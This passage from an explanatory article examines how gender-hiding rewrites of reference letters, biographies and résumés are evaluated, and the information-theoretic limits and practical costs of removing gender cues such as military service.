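A harder test is to train a new classifier on rewritten letters, marked with the candidates' real genders, and then try it on rewritten letters it hasn't seen. Alexander and colleagues did this. He and colleagues trained their classifiers on original letters, so their low accuracies after rewriting come from the easier test. (The same caution applies to removing gender from a model's vectors, where a new classifier can sometimes recover what an old one no longer finds.)

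Testing with a new classifier also exposes a flaw in one common definition of success. Faustini and colleagues start with reviews for which a classifier correctly predicts the writer's gender, and count a rewrite as hiding gender if the classifier's prediction becomes wrong. With only two categories, a rewriter that always succeeded would reduce the classifier's accuracy on these reviews to 0%. Anyone who knew this could recover every writer's gender by reversing the predictions, and a new classifier would learn the reversal from its training examples. The goal should instead be an accuracy close to the majority baseline.

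### Human readers and language-model judges

If people will read the rewritten text, it makes sense to have people guess the gender as well as classifiers. A researcher can show readers rewritten letters, ask whether each describes a woman or a man, and compare their accuracy with the majority baseline and with their accuracy on the originals. Readers and classifiers may notice different things, so neither test can replace the other. Faustini and colleagues paid people to judge the opinions and grammar of rewritten reviews, but used only classifiers to guess the writers' gender.

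Readers' wrong assumptions about gender also matter for fair selection. If everyone who reads a letter about a surgeon pictures a man, their accuracy over many such letters may be no better than the baseline, but a female surgeon could still gain or lose from the assumption. A study of fairness should therefore record how often readers agree with each other and how sure they are, as well as how often they are right.

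Researchers now also use language models to judge the wording. *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to label each rewritten sentence as gendered or neutral, and reported the percentage labelled neutral. This method can detect gendered phrases that no list contains, but it only checks whether the wording is neutral, so a letter full of implicit gender cues can pass. GPT-4.1, one of the rewriters tested, is also an OpenAI model, and related models may overlook the same things.

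A 2026 competition in gender-inclusive rewriting used a language-model judge with fixed criteria, backed by human spot checks. According to Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, the judge scored each system separately on removing assumptions about gender, neutral wording, and quality, which included both fluency and preserved meaning. Their English entry received exactly 80% on all three. That could be a coincidence, but the scores may also reflect a single overall assessment, in which case they contain much less information than they seem to.

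### Word overlap

The oldest of the usual scores for meaning is BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation. It counts how many of the rewrite's words, and its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a comparison text. This can be the original or a rewrite that a person prepared. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the matching shares for each length, then

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

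where $B$ is 1 unless the rewrite is shorter than the comparison text, in which case it falls below 1. Without $B$, a program could score well by producing only the few words it was sure of.

Take "No women were hired" and "No people were hired". Three of the four words match, as does one of the three pairs ("were hired"). A version of BLEU that stopped at pairs would give $(3/4 \times 1/3)^{1/2} = 0.5$. Yet the claims are quite different. "Not one woman got a job" makes nearly the same claim as the original and scores zero, because it shares no words with it. (Full BLEU would also give "No people were hired" zero, because no run of three words matches. Researchers usually avoid this by adding up the counts over a whole test set.)

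In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) point out that BLEU gives important words no extra weight, penalises varied wording and doesn't reliably match people's judgements of meaning. Yet 15 of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed used BLEU or a similar metric. When a gender-neutral rewrite is compared with the original text, BLEU also penalises necessary changes, such as "she" to "they", and gives a perfect score if nothing has been changed.

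### Comparing vectors

*BERTScore* compares words by their vectors in a language model, so a synonym can count as a near match. These vectors depend on context, and "bank" has different ones in "river bank" and "bank loan". The program scales every vector to length 1, which makes the product of two vectors a measure of how similar their directions are. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. If the original's words have vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the rewrite's have $y_1, \dots, y_n$, then

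$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\, x_i \cdot y_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, x_i \cdot y_j \qquad \text{BERTScore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ is low if the rewrite leaves something out, and $P$ is low if it adds something.

Piergentili and colleagues chose BERTScore because neutral Italian often needs a different sentence structure, which BLEU would penalise, and because earlier work had found BERTScore fairly insensitive to neutralisation. This insensitivity is useful when the neutral word preserves the meaning, but a drawback when it doesn't. If "No women were hired" becomes "No people were hired", the new sentence may be false. Its BERTScore can still be high because the metric averages over words, and "no", "were" and "hired" match closely while "people" is a passable match for "women".

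Another option is to make one vector for each whole text, $u$ and $v$, and calculate their *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A paraphrase can score highly even if it rearranges the whole sentence. However, texts on the same subject tend to have similar vectors even when they disagree, and changing one word in a long letter moves its vector very little.

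### Two-way entailment

One sentence *entails* another if the other must be true whenever the first is. If two sentences entail each other, they make the same claim. A classifier can learn to recognise entailment from pairs of sentences that people have labelled. This test is close to the truth test for gendered words, and it is the only automatic test described here that directly checks whether a claim has changed.

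Applied strictly, though, two-way entailment rejects every successful neutralisation.

| Original | Rewrite | Does the original entail the rewrite? | Does the rewrite entail the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No women were hired. | No people were hired. | No | Yes |
| She found the dosage error. | They found the dosage error. | Yes | No, because "they" could be a man |
| She found the dosage error. | They looked at the dosage tables. | Yes | No, because looking isn't finding |

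The second row contains a good rewrite and the third a poor one, but both fail only the reverse test, so dropping that test would let both pass. A better solution is to add the missing gender to the rewrite before running the test. "The candidate is a woman. They found the dosage error" entails "She found the dosage error", so the good rewrite passes. "The candidate is a woman. They looked at the dosage tables" still doesn't entail it, because the achievement is missing.

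Entailment classifiers make mistakes, particularly when a conclusion depends on specialist knowledge. Like the truth test, they also miss changes of tone.

### Retained labels

Faustini and colleagues sort reviews into bad, mixed and good, and report the share of rewritten reviews that a classifier places in the same category as before. Checking whether labels are retained is a coarse measure, but the result is easier to interpret than a similarity score such as 0.87.

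A classifier may still predict a label from rewritten text almost as well as from the original, even when the rewriting has severely damaged the text. He et al. tested a version of their rewriter that skipped finding the gendered words. It reduced the gender classifier's accuracy to 50%, but its output was often nonsense. A sentence about a student who was popular in the classroom became one that began "A class almost one third time I got on the topic". The average BLEU score against the originals was only 0.08. Yet a classifier that predicted whether the university had admitted the applicant was still right 59% of the time, compared with 63% for the originals. Admission was so hard to predict from the original sentences that there was little accuracy to lose. Testing whether a label can still be predicted is useful only if the classifier predicts it well from the original text, and clearly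 better than always guessing the most common label.

### How similar is similar enough?

Researchers usually check automatic scores against human judgements, which depend on how the question is worded. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue against asking people how "similar" two texts are, because texts that differ by only a few words look similar even if their meanings differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that a rewrite should average at least 4.

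Some programs replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Hiding gender is a similar task, since the aim is also to defeat a classifier without changing the meaning. Two leading programs averaged only 3.28 and 2.70 for preserving meaning. One turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that matched people's judgements, and settled on a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts. One of the programs, TextFooler, had originally required only 0.5 between words. With the stricter limits and a grammar check, its average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but its success rate on one set of film reviews fell from 85% to 14%. Most of its earlier success had depended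 on bad substitutions. Removing only the threshold for words raised the success rate to 87%, while removing only the threshold for whole texts raised it to 45%, so checking each replacement mattered more than checking the overall similarity.

A program that hides gender by swapping words could succeed by doing the same kind of damage. But 0.98 isn't necessarily the right threshold for reference letters, because the right number depends on the model that produces the vectors and probably on the length of the texts.

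Later work hasn't produced a universal similarity threshold. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls measuring similarity an open problem. It compares the number of attacks that automatic evaluation counts as successful with the number left after human annotators remove those they think change the meaning. A large drop means the automatic check was too lenient. This comparison is expensive, but it works with any similarity score.

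Piergentili and colleagues used a method that takes fewer resources and measured how much professional rewriters change a sentence. The professionals' neutral versions had an average BERTScore of 0.933 against the gendered originals, with a standard deviation of 0.055, so the researchers treated 0.879 (one standard deviation below the average) as the bottom of the normal human range. That threshold is sensible for a single sentence but lenient for a system's average, because a system that averages 0.88 does noticeably worse than the professionals. The researchers also found signs that models trained on pairs with high BERTScores had partly learned to raise the score itself.

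People's ratings are more useful when they identify the kind of damage. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) uses a six-level scale, including one level for texts that share a topic but not a meaning and another for texts in which "some key information is different". "No people were hired" would belong in one of these low categories, although a rater judging similarity might score it highly.

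### Sentiment scores that react to "she"

Sentiment needs its own measure. "She is the best pharmacist I have ever worked with" and "They are a good pharmacist" are both positive, so a classifier with only the categories "positive" and "negative" gives them the same label. A graded score should detect the weaker praise in the second sentence, but it requires a model trained on people's ratings of sentiment strength. The classifier's probability for "positive" can't replace that score because it measures confidence in the label, and it may be 99% for both sentences.

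Sentiment models can also react to gender itself, which complicates using them to measure whether sentiment has been preserved. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested systems from a competition on pairs such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "dad". Of the 36 systems that rated sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1, 31 consistently scored one gender higher, with 22 favouring the female versions and nine the male ones. The average differences were small, at most 0.03, but the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. The five apparently neutral systems are not very reassuring, since most systems without a consistent difference were also poor at their main task.

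A sentiment model can score gendered and neutral pronouns differently, which confounds any comparison of a letter before and after rewriting. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.85 when "she" becomes "they", the letter may have become less warm, or the model may score "she" higher than "they".

Newer sentiment models still have the problem, though in a minority of cases. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, tested 14 widely downloaded models and counted how often changing only the person's gender moved the score by more than 0.2. This happened in 5% to 6% of cases in three sets of test sentences and in 13% in a fourth. The fourth set came from crowd workers, and critics have pointed out that some of its pairs are faulty, so the lower figures are probably more accurate. Small differences in phrasing also mattered, with some models treating "he" and "she" alike in a sentence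 about an extremely competitive person but differently when the person "wasn't competitive at all".

General-purpose language models may be less affected by gendered wording. For *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 descriptions of people, in male, female and neutral versions, and asked them to choose from 26 emotions. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, showed no statistically significant difference between men and women for any emotion. GPT-4o mini and Mistral each showed a difference for one emotion, and LLaMA for two. With 26 comparisons per model, about one false positive is expected by chance. But the researchers compared totals, so they would miss a model adding "happiness" to one woman's description and removing it from another's. They also tested only for differences between men and women,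 and not for the effect of replacing a gendered word with a neutral one, as a rewriter does.

*The Lou Dataset* (2024) reworded German texts in gender-fair language and tested whether this changed classifiers' predictions. On average, 4.6% of predictions changed. The proportion reached 10.9% for detecting toxic comments and was lowest for a sentiment task.

A second scorer of a different type offers some protection. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) scored the output of 22 language models with a neural sentiment model and then with VADER, which uses a dictionary and fixed rules. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.785 and ranked the models in broadly the same order. This supports the ranking, but is weaker evidence about any individual text. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) made a more direct check by swapping the gendered words in models' stories and measuring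 the stories again. The stories still favoured women overall in their share of positive sentences, but the direction changed in about 17% of individual cases.

For a rewriter, the natural control is a version of the original with only its explicit gender cues replaced. Suppose the original letter scores 0.90, the version with "they" scores 0.87, and the full rewrite scores 0.80. The full rewrite should be compared with the "they" version, because neither contains "she". The 0.03 drop from the original to the "they" version is probably due to the model scoring the pronouns differently. It might be a real change if the replaced word expressed an attitude, as "spinster" does, so someone should still check the replaced words.

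### Turning two scores into one

Suppose system A scores 0.95 for removing gender and 0.60 for preserving meaning, while system B scores 0.75 and 0.80. Which system is better depends on how one combines the scores.

| Way of combining the scores | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.775 | 0.775 | Tie |
| Geometric mean | 0.755 | 0.775 | B |
| Two removal scores and one quality score | 0.833 | 0.767 | A |

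The geometric mean of the gender-removal and meaning-preservation scores is the square root of their product. It favours systems that balance the two, and it is zero if either score is zero. A rewriter that changes nothing, scoring 0 for removal and 1 for meaning, would have a plain mean of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.

The last row follows the 2026 competition, which averaged two removal scores with one quality score. If A gets 0.95 on both removal scores, its total is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.60)/3. Removal therefore counts twice as much as quality, and meaning counts for less than a third of the total because quality also includes fluency. This weighting may suit a competition in inclusive wording, but it would be a strange way to choose a rewriter for reference letters, where a false claim can keep someone from getting a job.

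An equally weighted average of BERTScore and the percentage of neutral sentences may not give the two measures equal influence. Professional rewriters' BERTScores mostly lie in a narrow band near 0.93, while the percentage of neutral sentences can vary across nearly the whole range from 0 to 100, so differences in the average would come almost entirely from differences in neutrality.

Plotting the scores avoids choosing weights too early. Piergentili and colleagues put neutrality on one axis and BERTScore on the other, so the best systems appear towards the top right. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. B would dominate a system C that scored 0.70 for removal and 0.75 for meaning, because B scores higher on both. Neither A nor B dominates the other. Systems that no other system dominates form the *Pareto front*, and the choice among them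 depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a removal score of at least 0.90 has to accept A's lower meaning score or find a better rewriter.

### Checking the same sentence twice

Averages over a test set also don't show whether the same texts both lose their gender information and keep their meaning. Krishna and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a related task, making informal sentences formal, with a deliberately useless program that copied some sentences unchanged and replaced the rest with random formal sentences. The copies kept their meaning and the random sentences were formal, so the averages for meaning and style both looked reasonable. When the researchers took the geometric mean of the averages for style, meaning and fluency, the program scored 58.9 out of 100, slightly higher than two real systems, which scored 58.7 and 58.5.

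Their solution was to multiply the scores for each sentence before averaging:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \text{style}(s) \times \text{meaning}(s) \times \text{fluency}(s)$$

Style and fluency are each scored 0 or 1, so a sentence that fails either one contributes nothing to the overall score. On this measure, the useless program's score fell to 7.3, while the real systems scored 20.0 and 18.6. Only three of the 23 earlier papers had combined their scores sentence by sentence.

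The same calculation could distinguish A from B. Suppose their scores are the shares of texts that pass each test. The share that passes both must then be between 55% and 60% for A, but could be anywhere from 55% to 75% for B. We can't tell from the averages whether B is much better than A or no better at all.

Faustini and colleagues are right to require that gender removal and meaning preservation succeed in the same text, despite the problem with counting wrong guesses. A single right or wrong guess is also poor evidence of whether gender is hidden, because a classifier with no information will still be right about half the time if the genders are equally common. A better test would require the classifier's probability for each text to stay close to the baseline.

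Removal also has to work for the whole letter, because one surviving "she" is enough to reveal the candidate's gender. If a rewriter succeeds on 95% of sentences and its failures are independent, only about 36% of twenty-sentence letters will have no failures.

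## Why can hiding gender remove other facts as well?

Even a rewriter that makes no careless mistakes may have to remove other facts to hide gender, because those facts can reveal it. For example, if many more men than women in a group served in the military, a biography from that group that mentions military service is probably about a man, even if every pronoun is "they". Hiding the subject's gender then means saying less about the service. How much less depends on how closely gender and military service are related in the group.

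### The most that can survive

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a reader is about a fact before reading anything. A fact that is true of half the people in a group has an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss. A fact that is true of everyone has an entropy of zero, because there is nothing to find out. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

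*Mutual information* measures how much a text reduces readers' uncertainty about a fact, on average. If readers are as unsure after reading a set of biographies as they were before, the biographies carry no information about the fact.

Let $G$ be gender, $Y$ another fact and $Z$ the rewritten text. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the fact, $H(Y \mid G)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the gender, and $I(Z;Y)$ is what the text reveals about the fact. A text can't reveal more about the fact alone than about the fact and the gender together, so $I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;Y,G)$. What it reveals about the two together is what it reveals about gender, plus what it adds about the fact for someone who knows the gender:

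$$I(Z;Y,G) = I(Z;G) + I(Z;Y \mid G)$$

If the rewriting hides gender completely, $I(Z;G)$ is zero and only the last term remains. That term can't be larger than the uncertainty it removes, which gives the limit:

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;Y \mid G) \le H(Y \mid G)$$

Nothing here requires $Z$ to be a text. It could be a vector inside a model, so erasing gender there faces the same limit.

Suppose a collection contains biographies of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and that 600 of the men and 20 of the women served in the military. Overall, 31% served, which gives military service an entropy of 0.893 bits. The entropy is 0.971 bits among the men and only 0.141 bits among the women, because almost none of the women served. If the edited biographies reveal nothing about gender, they can keep at most the average of those two values, 0.556 bits, so more than a third of the information about service must be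 lost.

The true maximum is lower still. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, prove that when gender and the fact each have two values, and the original reveals both, the most that can survive is

$$H(Y) - \Delta \cdot H(G)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups' rates. Here that is 0.893 − 0.58 × 1, or 0.313 bits. A rewriter could reach this maximum by sorting the biographies as follows.

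| What the biography says | Men | Women | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person served | 20 | 20 | The person served |
| The person did not serve | 400 | 400 | The person did not serve |
| Nothing about service | 580, who all served | 580, none of whom served | Even odds |

Each row has as many men as women, so no biography reveals its subject's gender. Information is lost in the last row, which has more than half the biographies. A reader who later learned the subjects' genders could work out who in that row had served, which is why the first bound was higher.

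Real biographies rarely mention that somebody did not serve. If the rewriter can only mention service or omit it, it can mention service for 20 men and 20 women, which leaves only 0.034 bits of information.

This scheme requires the rewriter to know everyone's gender, keep the fact for every woman who served and delete it for 29 out of 30 men who did. In *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015) prove that, in the yes-or-no case, a rewriter that sees only whether someone served can't pass on anything about service without also revealing something about gender. So a program that treats men and women alike has to delete the fact for everyone to hide gender.

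*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) adds a cap on how much of the original the released version may retain. Above a certain point, raising the cap doesn't increase the amount of useful information that can be kept while completely hiding the sensitive information.

### The limit as a number of mistakes

This loss can be measured in wrong guesses as well as in bits. Suppose a program reads the rewritten biographies and guesses who served. If the biographies reveal nothing about gender, the program must guess "served" equally often for men and women, say for 10% of each. Since 60% of the men and 2% of the women served, it is wrong about at least 50% of the men and 8% of the women. Guessing "served" more often lowers the minimum error for men and raises it for women by the same amount, so the two error rates always sum to at least 58%.

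Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this for any method of hiding gender and any method of guessing. The two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference between their true rates. In the example, the groups are the same size, so the overall error rate is the average of the two and must be at least 29%. Someone who read nothing and always answered "did not serve" would be wrong 31% of the time. For this question, reading biographies that hide gender completely can therefore lower the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

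Less of the other information is lost when the program hides gender only partially. If it can answer "served" for 35% of the men and 5% of the women, the minimum falls by the difference between those rates, 0.30, to 0.28.

Zhao and Gordon also ran an experiment on American census records from 1994 instead of text. A neural network predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. When the network was not trained to hide gender, its error rates for men and women summed to 0.275, and the share of men it predicted to have a high income was 0.189 higher than the share of women. Training it with moderate pressure to hide gender cut that difference to 0.032 and raised the summed error only to 0.295. With ten times the pressure, the difference fell only slightly further, to 0.028, while the summed error rose to 0.360.

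### When nothing has to be lost

If a fact is unrelated to gender, the limit forces no loss. If 31% of both the men and the women had served, a reader could learn nothing about someone's service from their gender, and the text could keep all 0.893 bits of information about service. Whether a fact is related to gender also depends on the group. Among applicants for a job open only to veterans, everyone served, so every letter can mention service without revealing anything about gender.

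The limit also doesn't apply to a rewriter that removes only explicit cues. "They served in the air force" uses neutral wording and keeps the fact, but it doesn't hide gender, because 97% of the people in the example who served are men.

Leininger and colleagues created a case in which hiding gender didn't need to remove any other facts. They paired each of 30 real job-seekers' profiles with 20 men's names and 20 women's, and had language models from 2024 and 2025 write German résumés from them. Every profile appeared equally often with both genders, so the qualifications couldn't reveal gender. Yet after the researchers had removed the names and neutralised the gendered nouns, a simple classifier still correctly guessed the gender of the assigned name for 82.5% of the résumés by GPT-4o mini, 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% of those by Qwen3-8B, compared with the 50% expected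 by chance.

The main cue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o mini favoured *Fachmann*, which the neutralising rules turned into *Fach-mann/-frau*, and Gemini favoured *Profi* (professional). These words mean much the same thing, so using *Fachkraft* for everyone should remove most of the cue without removing anyone's qualifications. The rules left the cue in place because they only changed words that mark gender.

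### "Air force" and "world war"

Real life stories are harder to strip of gender, because men and women have often done different things. In *Bias Aware AI*, a student report from the University at Buffalo, Saran and George tested how well models could predict gender from biographies and obituaries after three rounds of removal. The first round changed titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" to "Mx." The second changed pronouns to "they", using Sun and colleagues' program and extra code for sentences about several people. The third replaced the subject's name with "This person" and gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "chairman" with "chairperson".

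Three models then predicted the subject's gender. The first was a classifier that only counts words. The second was BERT, a language model from 2018, which they trained for the task. The third was Llama 2, which they only prompted. All three collections are mostly about men, so the table also gives the majority baseline, the score for always answering "man".

| Collection | Always "man" | Word counts | BERT | Llama 2 |
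|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBios (728,321 biographies) | 83% | 86.5% | 88.2% | 82.8% |
| Wikipedia biographies (99,994) | 70% | 92.7% | 87.7% | not reported |
| *New York Times* obituaries (26,661) | 82% | 89.2% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

Llama 2's 82.8% is no better than answering "man" every time, although Saran and George describe it as well above chance. Llama 2 may still have detected some gender information, as DistilBERT may have with the reference letters. BERT's result on the obituaries is much stronger evidence, because always answering "man" would be wrong for 18% of them and BERT was wrong for less than 4%.

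Not all of that accuracy came from implicit cues. BERT scored 96.5% after the first round and 96.4% after the third, a suspiciously small drop if the names had been removed. When the students grouped 1,200 of Llama 2's explanations by theme, 21% relied on names or parts of names that the software had missed. Another 28% relied on occupations. For example, the model assumed that a farmer who became a senator was a man. A model's explanation may not give the real reason for its answer, but the surviving names are an obvious weakness in the test.

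The word-counting classifier had learned to treat "air" and "world" as signs of a man because of the phrases "air force" and "world war". "Air force" occurred 782 times in men's obituaries and 11 times in women's. There are about 4.6 times as many obituaries of men, so the phrase was roughly 16 times as common per obituary. "World war" occurred 631 times for men and 14 times for women, which makes it about ten times as common per obituary.

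Other uses of "air", such as "fresh air" and "on the air", occurred 156 times in men's obituaries and 95 times in women's. Per obituary, these phrases were nearly three times as common for women, although Saran and George call the counts much more balanced. Deleting every "air" would therefore damage many sentences that don't suggest a man.

Saran and George recommend removing only the military phrases. This is more precise, but those phrases also state something important about a person's life. "They flew transport planes for the air force in the Second World War" would become "They flew transport planes", which could describe a cargo pilot in 1995. Saran and George acknowledge that removing "world war" removes substantial historical information along with the gender cue.

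The report's inconsistencies call for some caution. Its text gives "wife" as a strong sign of a man, but a table gives it as a sign of a woman. It ranks "world" below "air" even though it gives "world" the larger weight. It also says that war phrases make up 55.9% of the uses of "world" in men's obituaries, but it apparently counted "World War II" twice, once under "world war" and once separately, so the true share is probably about half that. The errors are hard to trace because the report extends an earlier paper that its reference list doesn't identify. Still, a ratio of 782 to 11 would remain lopsided even with considerable miscounting.

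### What scrubbing cost in practice

Saran and George did not measure how their removals affected any other use of the texts. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues measured such an effect for a much lighter removal in *Bias in Bios* (2019). They collected 397,340 online biographies, cut the opening sentence that stated each person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations the person had. They then deleted first names, pronouns, "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", which they call scrubbing, and retrained the classifiers, whose accuracy stayed roughly the same.

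This doesn't contradict the limit, because scrubbing didn't hide gender. On a set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, new classifiers guessed gender from the scrubbed biographies with 65.5% and 68.2% accuracy, against 50% for chance. Some of the clues were explicit ones that the short list had left in, such as "mother" and "female". A longer list would catch those, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found so many words correlated with gender that deleting them all wouldn't be feasible. (A newer option is to have a language model rewrite the whole biography, as Soundararajan and Delany, in *GenWriter*, do.)

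Occupation is also as coarse a test as a review's star rating, because a biography can lose every achievement and still show that its subject is a surgeon. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (2024) and *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) use the same test for programs that anonymise biographies to hide people's identity rather than their gender. The 2026 task explicitly calls for removing specific achievements while keeping the general profession, which may suit privacy but would be a poor way to treat a job applicant.

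Parasurama and Sedoc went much further with résumés from eight American IT firms. They measured gender information by *AUC*, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a randomly chosen man's. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they removed names, contact details, gendered words and hobbies, a language model called BigBird still scored 0.82, even though they had matched the men and women for experience, education and skills. They then deleted the words that revealed the most about gender and checked how well a second model could still predict which applicants the firms had called back.

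Deleting the 10,000 most revealing words lowered the AUC for predicting gender to 0.72, and the screening model lost no performance until the AUC fell below about 0.7. After 40,000 deletions the AUC was 0.54, close to chance, but the screening model had become useless. The most revealing words help explain why. Words like "forklift" and "sergeant" pointed to men, and "receptionist" and "pediatric" to women, but such words also describe what someone has done for a living.

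The exact trade-off is uncertain. The researchers didn't retrain the gender classifier after each round of deletions, and a retrained one would probably find more gender information than these scores suggest. They seem not to have retrained the screening model either, and it might have done better if trained on résumés with the same deletions. Callbacks are also a flawed measure of success. If recruiters favoured men, a model that couldn't detect gender would predict their decisions less accurately, so some of the measured drop in performance would come from no longer reproducing their bias.

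In newer tests, researchers write the résumés themselves, which lets them add details unrelated to the job. Tan and colleagues tested 18 language models this way in 2026. The models identified the applicant's gender from languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980, and hobbies and activities were the most useful cues. The added details also changed which applicants did well, with the models favouring details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. An employer would lose very little by deleting such details.

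But a cue that a model can detect doesn't always affect its decisions. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) ran a similar test for ethnicity with nine models. The models identified the intended group in 76% of cases from a short passage about interests and community work. The clues were spread through the sentences, so the only reliable remedy was to delete the whole passage. Yet when the models scored applicants out of 100, any effect common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points. When forced to choose between two equal candidates, the models mostly picked whichever came first. When ties were allowed, most models declared one at least 94% of the time. Tan and colleagues did allow ties, so forced choice doesn't explain their result, but the two studies suggest that the harm from a surviving cue varies a lot with the models and the test.

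### A proxy or a piece of evidence?

A *proxy* is a fact that suggests another fact, as military service can suggest that someone is a man. Suppose an airline is hiring a maintenance manager, and one applicant spent eight years repairing aircraft in the air force. This experience suggests that the applicant is a man, but it is also an excellent reason to hire the applicant.

People who would remove mentions of military service can argue that armed forces long kept women out of many roles, so rewarding service passes some of that exclusion on to the next job. De-Arteaga and colleagues appeal to a principle from political philosophy that people have a duty not to harm others through actions that draw on, and would compound, injustices those others have already suffered. Their occupation classifiers show how this could happen. Before scrubbing, one correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons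 but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it identified. If a recruiter used its output to find candidates, and those candidates became the pool for the next search, the women's share would keep shrinking. Scrubbing reduced such gaps but didn't eliminate them.

A second argument for removal is that a model trained on a biased recruiter's decisions can learn to use hobbies or writing style as substitutes for gender, as Parasurama and Sedoc point out. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it.

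However, deleting mentions of air force service doesn't give anything back to the women the air force turned away, and it leaves the airline knowing less about everyone. It may most hurt the few women who did serve, because their experience is a rare advantage. Hiding gender only partially can be especially bad for them. If the rewriter deletes a woman's service but a reader can still tell from other clues that she is a woman, the reader will probably assume that she never served. In the example with 1,000 women, that assumption is right for 98% of them and wrong for the 20 who served.

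*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers a fairness rule that doesn't require hiding anything: a model should make mistakes equally often for each group. A model that is always right satisfies this rule even when the true rates of the predicted outcome differ between groups, whereas complete hiding would rule that model out. This addresses the objection about lost information but not the one about injustice, because even an accurate record of who served reflects who was allowed to serve.

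Comparing people of the same gender can show whether a fact is relevant to a job. If men with air-force experience maintain aircraft better than men without it, and the same is true among women, the experience is evidence of how well someone does the work. If the difference disappears within each gender, the experience was only a proxy for gender, and the rewriter can delete it without losing information about ability. An interest in football would probably fail this test for most jobs.

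The test depends on an unbiased measure of good work, which employers often lack. De-Arteaga and others later tried three common methods of making algorithms fairer on the same 397,340 biographies. According to UT Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* (2023), in fields with more men, the adjusted algorithms could still favour people who more closely resembled masculine stereotypes. If managers have the same preference, football might predict good ratings even among men, and would pass the test because of the managers' bias. Someone who accepts the argument about compounding injustice may also want to give less weight to a fact that does predict good work.

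In a job application, the rewriter can often keep the useful part of a fact. If an airline is hiring a mechanic, "eight years repairing turboprop engines in the air force" can become "eight years repairing turboprop engines" and still include most of what the airline needs to know. The applicant is still probably a man, because most aircraft mechanics are, but the rewriter can't remove that clue without removing the experience the airline is asking for. In an obituary, the rewriter can't drop the air force without losing part of the person's life story.

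## Can a description of a person lose its gender cues and keep its praise?

Praise can reveal gender, just as a military record can. If referees call women "delightful" more often than men, the word is both a gender cue and a compliment, so deleting it also makes the letter less warm. How often this happens depends on how differently people praise men and women.

### What referees praise

Researchers often divide the praise in reference letters into *agentic* words, such as "ambitious" and "confident", which suggest someone who takes charge and gets things done, and *communal* words, such as "kind" and "helpful", which suggest someone who is good to other people. Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009), in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, counted both in 624 letters for applicants to junior posts in an American psychology department. Women's letters had more communal adjectives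 and men's had more agentic ones, even after the researchers allowed for publications, honours and teaching experience. The differences were small. Communal adjectives averaged 0.69% of the words, or three to four in a 500-word letter.

The researchers then removed the names, changed the pronouns to forms like "he/she", and asked six psychology professors to rate how hireable each applicant seemed. Even with these explicit cues hidden, applicants whose letters used more communal language, such as praise for their warmth, got lower ratings. But the communal measure also counted mentions of other people, such as "colleagues" and "family", so the warm adjectives may not have caused the lower ratings. Although women's letters were more communal, Madera and colleagues found no overall relation between an applicant's gender and the ratings.

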